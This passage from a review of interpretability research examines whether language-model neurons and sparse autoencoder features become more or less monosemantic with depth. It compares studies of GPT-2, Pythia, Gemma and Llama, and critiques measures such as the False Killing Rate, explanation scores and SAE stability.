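3. Subtract the second result from the first, and average over the four other models.

They called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and different kinds appeared at different depths:

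| What the neuron responds to or does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|
| Fires on a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Fires at particular positions in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Fires according to the previous token, such as one with a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Fires on a grammatical property, such as negation or plurals | No particular depth |
| Raises the probability of a set of related next tokens | Second half, increasingly towards the end |
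| Lowers the probability of a set of related next tokens | Last few layers |

Word neurons were the most common kind, which supports the finding of Voita and colleagues that early layers have dedicated word detectors. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that fires most strongly on that letter and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. They also found many non-universal neurons, mostly in the first quarter of the network, that are active on a large share of all tokens. Early layers therefore seem to contain some of the most specific neurons and some of the least specific.

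These results also suggest that a very negative weight-bias product is a poor guide to whether a neuron is polysemantic. Universal neurons tended to have larger weights and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer, which makes the product strongly negative. The 2023 paper interpreted a strongly negative product as a sign of superposition, but universal neurons also fire rarely and strongly, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. Because the comparison was within layers, it does not explain why early layers differ from later ones.

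A universal neuron is not necessarily monosemantic, either. The researchers found many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. One explanation they consider is that such neurons share a frequent trigger, but each also responds to its own set of rarer ones.

### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues base their case for the middle layers on context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage. In their 2023 study of Pythia, they expected these properties to have dedicated neurons because the properties are important and hard to store in superposition. They used each neuron's average activation over a passage to probe for nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, and found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent office documents.

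A neuron that fires only on French nouns could have a high average activation, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded activations on every token. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B, fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. They report that neurons like this are mostly in the middle layers.

They then tested the neurons by ablation, fixing one neuron at zero on every token and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Ablating a context neuron hurt predictions in its own context and barely affected them in others. This is better evidence of monosemanticity than activations alone, since ablating a neuron that was also important in other contexts should have hurt predictions there too.

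Removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by an average of 8% in Pythia-70M but only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, so it shrank roughly in line with the neuron's share of the network. The larger model's French neuron could be just as monosemantic as the smaller model's and matter less. The researchers also found neurons that predict a person's gender, their occupation and whether they are alive, but ablating these neurons barely affected the model's ability to classify people by those properties.

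Sparse probing covers only labelled concepts, so this evidence suggests only that neurons for languages and document types are most common in the middle layers. Most other neurons there could still be polysemantic.

### The False Killing Rate

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the middle layers. They wanted to suppress monosemantic neurons during training, and needed to know how often their method would suppress the wrong activations. To measure this, they defined the False Killing Rate, which builds on the Monosemanticity Score. With a threshold of 2%, it works as follows for each layer:

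1. For each neuron, find the label on which its average score is highest, such as French. Treat this as the neuron's own label.
2. Across all neurons and texts, select the highest 2% of scores. These are the activations that the method would suppress.
3. Calculate the share of them that occurred on texts without the neuron's own label:

False Killing Rate = high scores on texts without the neuron's own label / all high scores

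For example, if a neuron labeled French scores very high on a Dutch text, suppressing that activation counts as a false killing. A layer whose neurons are unusually active only on texts with their own label would have a false killing rate of 0. If high scores were unrelated to the labels and there were nine equally common languages, the rate would be about 8/9, or 89%.

In Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rate was highest in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the middle layers are the most polysemantic. They suggest that the first and last layers are more monosemantic because they are closer to specific inputs and outputs.

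However, the False Killing Rate depends heavily on the labels. When Wang and colleagues selected the top 1% of scores in Pythia-70M, the rate was 5.2% for natural languages, 21.8% for sources of text and 67% for programming languages. The labels can also hide polysemanticity. A neuron that fires only on 20 unrelated German words would have a rate of 0 on the language texts, because all of those words have the same label. The first layers can therefore have a low rate even though Gurnee and colleagues found polysemantic phrase neurons there.

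It is also unclear whether Wang and colleagues measured neurons in the usual sense. They report 5,242,880 neurons in one layer of Pythia-2.8B, but the layer's feed-forward block has only 10,240. Their figure equals the width of the residual stream (2,560) times the number of tokens in a full input (2,048). They also applied their training method to the output of whole layers. If they calculated the False Killing Rate there too, the results describe coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect these to line up with concepts.

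### Explanation scores in later layers

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did the most complete survey, scoring explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, without choosing a list of concepts in advance. The average score was only 0.15, and scores fell with depth, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. The OpenAI team found just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) with a score of at least 0.8, and described most of them as "not very interesting".

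The decline is probably uneven. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10, which is about a fifth of the way through the model. If scores fell steadily from the first layer to the last, layer 10 should be well above the overall average, but the two are almost equal. (The comparison assumes that both averages come from the same type of scoring.)

A layer whose neurons score low can still have clear features. In layer 10, Bills and colleagues started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to make them easier to explain. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons.

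Explanation scores may also underrate late neurons in particular, because the scores are based on the text that activates a neuron and not on the neuron's effect. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on the next token by multiplying its output weights by the model's final matrix. One neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Its effect is easy to describe, but many different words can come before a year, so the texts that activate it could look unrelated. Neurons with a clear effect on a small set of tokens became increasingly common from about halfway through the model's layers. The pattern held across all five GPT-2 models and was much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

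Yan and colleagues also found that later layers were more monosemantic in several GPT-2 models and the similar GPT-Neo, using the weight-bias product. This agrees with the result for Pythia, but both results use the same questionable measure. For Llama-2-7B, they instead measured monosemanticity by feature decorrelation, which dropped in the later layers. The two measures therefore gave different results for the later layers, although they were applied to different models.

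The decline in explanation scores may not occur in other architectures. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* compared GPT-2 with CRATE, a type of transformer designed to produce sparse activations. In models with up to 12 layers, CRATE's neurons scored higher than GPT-2's in almost every layer, and their scores varied less from one layer to the next.

### Newer studies of GPT-2 and Llama

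*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds evidence about depth, though it doesn't measure the share of monosemantic neurons in each layer. It followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages of training.

Ablating these neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse, and those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect on the output. The layer with the most of these neurons may therefore not be where they influence the output most, which is a reason to be cautious about using monosemanticity to choose where to intervene.

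*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3 that respond selectively to personality traits and kept the top 1,000 for each trait. These neurons were concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Neurons for agreeableness were also abundant in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness were more common in the middle and later layers.

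Choosing the top 1,000 neurons always gives 1,000 neurons to plot, even if they are only weakly selective. A neuron that prefers text about agreeableness may also respond to other things. But the differences between traits suggest that there may be no single best depth, even within one model and one method.

### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

Differences in model size could explain some of the disagreement if neurons become less monosemantic as models grow, and there is some evidence that they do. Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores fell sharply in larger models, which OpenAI suggests may be because later layers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues found that the False Killing Rate rose with model size.

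In a separate test on their random sample of neurons from each model, Wang and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare each neuron's Monosemanticity Scores on its own label with its scores on all texts. The statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. It generally fell as models grew, on all three sets of labels.

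However, the statistic can also fall when neurons become more specific. Suppose there are nine equally common languages and a neuron fires on every French text and no others. All French texts have a high score, compared with 1/9 of texts overall, so the statistic is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If a second neuron fires only on French texts about fishing, which make up a tenth of French texts, its statistic is 1/10 − 1/90, or 0.09, even though it is just as monosemantic as the first.

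There is some evidence that neurons become more specific in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron in the larger model would then predict capitals well. Overall, though, their probes needed fewer neurons in larger Pythia models, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people. The number needed changed little for parts of speech and two-word phrases, and the smallest models had the best single neurons for some of the simplest properties of text.

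In the OPT models, Voita and colleagues found that the number of token detectors increased with size. Yan and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in the weight-bias product. By that measure, GPT-2 large and XL were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the larger GPT-Neo-2.7B was less monosemantic than all three GPT-2 models. Yan and colleagues also cite Gurnee and colleagues' results for Pythia, in which the 410-million-parameter model looked more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model looked less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one.

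Universal neurons give an equally mixed picture. They made up 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 small and about 1.3% in the larger GPT-2 medium, which could suggest a decline with size. But the share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. Model size therefore does not resolve the disagreement about depth, and even studies of the same family of models reach different conclusions:

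| Study | Models | Measure or type of neuron | Most monosemantic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Context neurons found by sparse probing | Middle layers |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Weight-bias product | After the first quarter |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 66B | Token detectors | First half |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Explain-and-simulate scoring | Early layers |
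| Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M | Universal neurons | Varies by type of neuron |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo | Weight-bias product | Later layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | False Killing Rate | First and last layers |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | GPT-2 | Growth in universal neurons during training | Later layers |
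| *Psychological Concept Neurons* | Llama 3 | Neurons selective for personality traits | Layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19 |

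## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders become clearer with depth?

Sparse autoencoders can extract features even from layers full of polysemantic neurons, so they should allow a fairer comparison between layers, but the results still conflict. In a small Pythia model, SAE features lost most of their advantage over other directions in the later layers. In Gemma-2-9B they scored lowest about halfway through the model, and in newer work on Gemma and Llama they became clearer with depth. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so some of these differences may come from the autoencoders rather than the language models.

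### The early result in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers. In each layer, they compared 150 SAE features with directions from four other sources: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most) and independent component analysis (which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible). They scored all the features and directions by explain-and-simulate.

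In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4, their scores were about the same as those from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely higher than those of the other directions.

The paper offers two explanations. Either SAEs work less well in later layers, or the scoring method underrates later features, as it may underrate late neurons. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and many are easier to describe by their effect on the next token. For example, one feature in the last layer responds to tokens inside parentheses. When Cunningham and colleagues passed its direction through the model's final matrix, the tokens it favoured most were all versions of a closing parenthesis. Its role is obvious from this output but harder to see from the input, because dates, acronyms and ordinary phrases can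 all come before a closing parenthesis.

Two checks make some simpler explanations less likely. When only random fragments of text were used, the SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Dictionary size made little difference to the scores, even when the dictionary had fewer directions than the stream had dimensions.

However, the gap between SAE features and other directions can shrink because the other directions become easier to explain. The scoring also skipped any feature active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so if features in later layers fire more rarely, more of them would have been left out. Missing features were a bigger problem when Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on feed-forward neurons, because many SAE features outside the early layers never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half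 might be active enough to score.

### Three depths in Gemma-2-9B

Google DeepMind later trained SAEs on a much larger scale. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 of them, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A companion paper, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), reports ratings of how interpretable such features are. It examined SAEs with about 131,000 features after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its 42 layers. The researchers trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in each of these layers.

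They compared three designs, which differ in how they decide which features are active:

- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.
- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly.

Five people each judged whether one feature from each of 81 SAEs was mostly monosemantic, answering yes, maybe or no. The three SAE designs received similar ratings. The paper reports these 405 judgements for each design but not for each layer, so they can't be used to tell whether features become clearer with depth.

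Automated scores do not rise steadily with depth. Google's Gemini Flash model explained 1,000 features from each of 154 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then predicted their activations. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were lowest at layer 20, the middle of the three layers tested. Three layers are too few to show whether clarity dips throughout the middle of the model or only around layer 20. Gemini Flash also made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, which makes high scores easier to achieve, and the averages combine SAEs that use very different numbers of features at once.

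Other measures provide little evidence about how clarity changes with depth. Paulo and Belrose's own attempt at the intruder test covered too few features to compare layers reliably, and Fereidouni and colleagues' concept separability scores compare SAE features with ordinary activations, not one layer with another.

### Clearer features in deeper layers of Gemma and Llama

The best evidence that features become clearer with depth comes from Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They wanted to find a model's basic units of representation, which they call atoms. In practice, these are the features of JumpReLU SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations almost perfectly. They trained the SAEs on the last-token activations of about 20,000 names of people, places and things, such as "Danielle Darrieux".

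To measure monosemanticity, the researchers collected the features activated by a varied set of names, including "Beijing", "Tim Duncan" and "Windows Vista". They drew ten features at random from each selected layer and listed every name that activated each one. GPT-5.2 judged the names, and the researchers checked its answers. Each layer's score is the average judged share across its ten features.

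| Model | Layers sampled | Features judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 41 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 29 | 60 |

Scores were generally higher in deeper layers and rose with model size. The Llama sample stops at layer 29 because training failed in the last two layers, where activations were unusually large. Hu and colleagues suggest that activations so close to the output may serve to predict the next token and no longer encode the name.

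If scores within a layer had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.09 for the average of ten features and about 0.13 for the difference between two layers' averages. A gap of 0.2 could then easily arise by chance, so a similar tendency in three models is more convincing than any single gap.

The wording of the question also affects the scores. GPT-5.2 had to find the largest group of names that refer to "the same type of real-world concept". A feature that responds to one token or spelling would score badly if that token occurs in the names of a film, a politician and a village, even though the feature has a single clear trigger. If early SAE features often respond to particular words, as some early neurons do, the question would make early layers look less monosemantic than they are.

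Some of the clearest features in later layers would also score worse under a strict reading. One feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B fires on "Honolulu", "aloha", "Hawaii", "Hawaiian Islands", "Mauna Kea", "USS Honolulu", "Aloha Stadium" and the names of two former mayors of Honolulu. Hu and colleagues present it as clearly monosemantic because all of these relate to Hawaii. But they include places, people, a ship and a greeting, and the largest of these groups contains only about half of the nine terms.

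### How features change from one layer to the next

The same paper lists every feature that "Beijing" activates in layers 1 to 6 of Gemma-2-2B. The table below shows two from each layer, one with a fairly clear theme and one without.

| Layer | Names that activate a clearer feature | Names that activate a less clear feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shanghai, Beijing | Beijing, Swann Memorial Fountain, Charles Chilton, Otto Neurath |
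| 2 | Beijing, Ankara, Cairo, Dublin, Tokyo and many other cities | Beijing, Tarnobrzeg Voivodeship, Yakuza, Longs Peak, Jeep Wrangler |
| 3 | Shanghai, Beijing | Beijing, Madrid, Mariano Gonzalvo |
| 4 | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Macau, Hong Kong, Chongqing, Shenzhen, Wuhan | Beijing, Cadbury |
| 5 | Moscow, Ankara, Beijing, Jakarta, Madrid | Beijing, Holycross-Ballycahill GAA (an Irish sports club) |
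| 6 | Beijing, Shanghai, Yangtze, Taobao, Qing dynasty and 12 other names connected with China | Johannesburg, Shanghai, Beijing, Colombo, Prafulla Chandra Ghosh |

Features for Chinese cities appear early and become broader with depth. By layer 6, one feature covers cities, a river, several companies and a dynasty. Another feature in that layer covers cities and countries across East Asia, so the layer has both more general and more specific features.

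The clarity of the features varies unevenly from layer to layer. Layers 4 and 6 each have one "Beijing" feature that is specific to China, but none of the four in layer 5 is. If places count as one category, the average judged share of all the "Beijing" features is about 0.64 in layer 1, 0.89 in layer 4 and 0.63 in layer 5. Neighbouring layers can therefore differ as much as distant ones. The model may still represent Chinese cities in layer 5, because each layer's SAE is trained separately and may divide up the same information differently.

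Features can also persist across layers, because the residual stream accumulates every layer's output. An SAE trained on the stream at layer 20 may find a feature that layer 2 created. Cunningham and colleagues found that many SAE features in successive layers of Pythia-70M's residual stream correspond to similar concepts and point in similar directions. An SAE trained on the output of a feed-forward block finds only what that block adds. Results from the two locations therefore measure somewhat different things, since clear features late in the stream may be left over from earlier layers.

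Some features combine earlier ones. To find out what activates the closing-parenthesis feature in the last layer, Cunningham and colleagues did the following:

1. They found the feature's highest activation on their texts and sampled 20 passages on which it reached at least half of that value.
2. They ablated each SAE feature in the previous layer, one at a time, and measured how much the activation fell.
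3. They took the features with the largest effects and could then repeat the process one layer further back.

This produced a tree of features across layers. The earlier features detect various situations before a closing parenthesis, and the last one combines them into a single prediction. Here a later feature has more varied triggers than the features that feed into it but a simpler effect on the output.

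Hu and colleagues, in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, studied how features combine on a larger scale. They used HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe words by basic units of meaning called sememes. For each of 2,135 sememes, they used the F1 score to compare the set of words that have that sememe with the set of words that activate each SAE feature in any layer. Only about 1% of sememes had a single feature that matched almost completely. They then combined features by repeatedly adding the one that improved the F1 score most. For most sememes, this took more than six features, which could come from different layers.

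This suggests that many human concepts have no single feature in any one layer. But the improvement comes partly from searching so many features, about 147,000 in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, or 3.8 million in total. The search could often find one that added a few missing words and no wrong ones. The final F1 score did not depend on how widely the chosen features were spread across layers.

### How an autoencoder can create a trend with depth

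No trend with depth has yet appeared consistently across models and SAE designs. The decline in Pythia-70M was found using SAEs with an ordinary ReLU, while the increase in Gemma and Llama was found using JumpReLU SAEs and a different measure. The low scores at layer 20 come from a study of three SAE designs in only one model. Several properties of the autoencoders can also change with depth, even if researchers use the same settings in every layer.

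Training can push an SAE to use few features more strongly in some layers than in others. Suppose the activations in a later layer are ten times larger than those in an early one. The same relative error then adds 100 times as much to the reconstruction loss, which is squared, while the sparsity loss rises only tenfold. The sparsity loss therefore counts for a tenth as much relative to the reconstruction loss, so the SAE will tend to use more features at once.

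According to Lieberum and colleagues, the size of activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer, so they rescaled activations before training. Cunningham and colleagues gave the sparsity loss the same weight in every layer. Unless they also rescaled the activations, any growth in activation size with depth would have weakened the push for sparsity in later layers, the same layers where their features lost their advantage.

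Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of SAE matters. They measured what they call stability, which concerns whether activations can be split into features in only one way. Suppose a model has a feature for French along (1, 0), one for questions along (0, 1), and one for French questions along (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the first two features are both present or that only the third is. To rule out such ambiguity when an input has at most K active features, it is enough that

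μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two features, measured by a version of cosine similarity that corrects for uneven variation in the activations. With two active features the limit is 1/3, and in the example μ is 0.71 even without that correction. With 10 active features the limit is 0.053, and with 50 it is 0.010. Real SAEs rarely meet the condition for every input and every pair of features. The stability score is therefore the largest fraction q for which the condition holds when K and μ are set high enough to cover a fraction q of the inputs and of the pairs.

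In the layers of Gemma-2-2B for which Hu and colleagues trained both designs, the results differed sharply:

| Layer | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Stability, JumpReLU | Variance explained, ReLU | Stability, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 99.93% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 67.1% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 93.8% | 56.5% |
| 11 | 99.92% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 99.73% | 99.6% | 91.0% | 41.7% |

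Stability halved between layers 5 and 13 with ReLU SAEs but barely changed with JumpReLU SAEs. Someone using only ReLU SAEs might have concluded that the model's features become more entangled with depth. Making the ReLU dictionary up to 75% larger at layer 10 slightly reduced stability.

Stability is related to monosemanticity but does not guarantee it, since features can be easy to tell apart and still have several unrelated triggers. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu and colleagues compared five SAE designs in eight combinations of model and dataset, including two image generators. The rank correlation between stability and the judged share was 0.71 over all 40 cases. Within individual models, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

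That paper also suggests that the decline in the ReLU SAEs was largely a training problem. Hu and colleagues noticed that SAEs trained on unscaled activations from Gemma-2-2B became increasingly unstable in deeper layers, mostly because the activations varied so much in size. Rescaling the activations solved the problem. The new ReLU SAEs had an average stability of about 85% over six layers (95% confidence interval roughly ±7 percentage points). An interval this narrow means that none of the six layers can have scored below about 71%, including layer 10, where the earlier ReLU SAE had scored 47%. The researchers also changed the dictionary size and the weight of the sparsity loss, so rescaling may not be the only cause of the improvement.

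Dead features also complicate comparisons between layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that about 40% of the features in their original Gated SAEs at layer 20 almost never fired, while TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had few such features. A score that leaves out dead features covers a smaller part of the dictionary in some layers than in others.

Dictionary size can matter even when it is the same in every layer. In a larger dictionary, one general feature often splits into several specialised ones. If later layers represent more concepts, a dictionary of fixed size may have to cover them with broader features, which could look less monosemantic. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs in a full range of sizes to study this splitting, but only at one middle layer of each model, so their results do not show whether splitting changes with depth.

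Finally, SAEs reconstruct some layers better than others, and what an SAE fails to reconstruct does not affect its interpretability score. Hu and colleagues tested the larger Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and found that they explained an average of 76% of the variance across six layers (95% confidence interval: 62% to 89%). A poorly reconstructed layer may seem clear because the SAE has captured only the features that are easy to find.

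Better reconstruction does not guarantee clearer features, either. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for separating the concepts in DINOv2, a vision model. A JumpReLU SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but its features scored 23 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 36 for the model's original neurons. A TopK SAE explained only 89% of the variance but scored 48. The JumpReLU SAE may have achieved its accuracy by using many features at once.

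Their own method, DUNE, avoids reconstruction error by splitting each neuron into several subunits. It finds the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation. Each group gets its own subunit, and DUNE divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their sum always equals the neuron's original value before the nonlinear function. In DINOv2, the subunits scored 65 for coherence and left the model's output unchanged.

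Comparing layers this way would rule out differences in reconstruction as an explanation for any trend. But DUNE's subunits are active on most inputs and can take negative values, so a subunit whose strongest activations share a clear theme may still respond weakly to many other things.

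## Why would depth change monosemanticity, and why do the measurements disagree?

Depth could affect monosemanticity because layers do different jobs, and superposition harms performance less on some jobs than on others. Early layers join tokens into words and phrases, middle layers compute properties of the wider text, and late layers turn these into a prediction. This account can reconcile some of the conflicting findings, but others probably conflict because they measure monosemanticity differently.

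### Why superposition is cheap for phrases

Tokens don't always match whole words. "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space, but otherwise it splits into "Har" and "vard". Gurnee and colleagues think that one of the main functions of the early layers is to combine such fragments into a larger "pseudo-vocabulary" of words, names and phrases. This vocabulary would be too big for each entry to have its own neuron. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues think it has probably learned about more people than that.

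Features that share neurons interfere with each other in two ways. In *alternating interference*, only one of two overlapping features is present, and the model has to tell which. In *simultaneous interference*, both are present, and the model has to avoid mistaking the combination for an unusually strong case of one of them. Suppose features A and B have an overlap of 0.3, and the model detects A by subtracting 0.3 from the signal x, applying ReLU and rescaling:

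reading = ReLU(x − 0.3) / 0.7

| Features present | x | Reading for A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.43 |

The threshold removes alternating interference but not simultaneous interference. If two features are independent and each is present with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p) and both with probability p². For p = 10%, these probabilities are 18% and 1%. For p = 0.1%, they are about 0.2% and 0.0001%. The benefit of representing a feature falls in proportion to p, while the harm from simultaneous interference falls in proportion to p², so for rare features the benefit far outweighs the harm. Two-word phrases never interfere simultaneously, because only one can end at a given token.

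Context features, such as whether the text is in French, are less suited to superposition. They hold for most tokens in a passage and occur together with many other features. They can also be a matter of degree, since a model may have to add up many small clues to recognise French. The threshold in the example would turn a weak signal of 0.3 for A into 0, so the model would lose that evidence. Because the language of a text affects most predictions, the model may do better to give it a whole neuron and avoid interference.

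This argument has gaps. Contexts can exclude each other too, and Gurnee and colleagues describe how a model could exploit this. Each of 100 neurons could represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, and later layers could use the context to tell which was meant. An important feature may also share its neuron with rare features that never occur alongside it, which researchers could easily miss. The theory also comes mainly from toy models that store features in superposition, and researchers know less about what happens when neurons compute with those features.

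Voita and colleagues use a similar argument to reach almost the opposite conclusion. They suggest that the patterns in early layers are few enough to have dedicated neurons, while the fine-grained concepts in later layers are too numerous. The two arguments are compatible for early layers, because a large model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has enough neurons for every token but not for all 2.5 billion possible pairs. Some pairs still get their own neurons, especially in the larger OPT models. For later layers, the prediction depends on whether the concepts considered are a few broad contexts or a huge number of specific meanings, and a layer may represent both.

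### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) divides a model's layers into four stages, based on 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers focuses on nearby tokens |
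| Feature engineering | Build concepts from the context | Probes for a word's meaning work best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn concepts into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway through and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than those that promote them |

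Lad and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 and Pythia models depend on each layer by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models still made 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, but changing the first layer severely damaged their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, which suggests that neighbouring layers perform overlapping computations.

The evidence for the second stage comes from two tests. The first tested whether a probe could tell if a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The second used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream partway through, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The predictions stayed very uncertain until about the middle of the model, even though the probes could already distinguish the word's meanings. The model therefore seems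 to represent many concepts before it uses them to choose a token.

For the third stage, Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons could predict that the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons that promote tokens predicted this better than any single neuron. So even when late neurons have clear individual effects, a simple property of the output can be spread over several of them.

These experiments support a division of labour between layers, but they do not measure monosemanticity. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may contain several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

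### Clear effects, unclear triggers

Late neurons and features may be easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers, as with the neuron that promotes years and the feature that predicts closing parentheses. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. It helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that is clear only when its triggers and effects are considered together.

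They compared descriptions of neurons and SAE features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One method described the text that activated a feature most strongly. Another passed the feature's direction through the model's final matrix and described the tokens it promoted or suppressed. A third amplified the feature and described the tokens whose scores changed most. The researchers then tested each description in two ways:

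- **Triggers:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group produced a higher average activation.
- **Effects:** The researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same for two random features. The description passed if a language model could match it to the right set of texts, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

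Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on triggers, and those based on output usually did better on effects, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points. For 100 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also compared a description based on activating text with one based on the final matrix. The two were similar for 41% of the features. In 23%, the output description was more general, in another 23% the two described complementary aspects, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The real disagreement may be greater, because this sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

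The final-matrix descriptions captured effects poorly in early layers and gradually improved with depth. This supports the idea that late features have clearer effects, but we would expect some improvement anyway, because an early feature acts mostly through the layers after it, and multiplying its direction by the final matrix skips most of what it does. The experiment also doesn't show that triggers become less clear with depth.

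*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) provides related evidence from models designed to have interpretable units. In these models, a concept that was not tied to any word in the middle layers could be read as tokens only in the final layers.

Early neurons can have clear effects too. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors push the residual stream away from the tokens that activate them. The neuron that detects "weather", for instance, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Scores based only on what activates a neuron are therefore incomplete at every depth, but they probably underrate late layers most.

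Studies that use both kinds of evidence can have a different problem. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell their explainer model that surface features are expected in shallow layers, abstract features in middle layers and output features in deep layers, so its labels are not independent evidence for that pattern.

### Different units and different concepts

Neurons and SAE features do not have to follow the same trend, since an easily interpreted feature can be spread across neurons that are hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly easier to explain on average and, in a separate test, more specific. The choice of unit therefore matters, but this comparison does not show how the gap changes with depth.

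Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish between superposition in the residual stream, which stores features, and superposition among neurons, which compute them. The amount of superposition could differ between the two even within one layer. If Wang and colleagues calculated their False Killing Rate on coordinates of the stream, a high rate in the middle layers is compatible with monosemantic context neurons in those layers.

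SAEs also capture more of the variance at some depths than at others. Zhuo and colleagues' SAEs for a 48-layer Qwen model left 12.6% of the variance unexplained at layer 4, 25.1% at layer 30 and 7.6% at layer 46.

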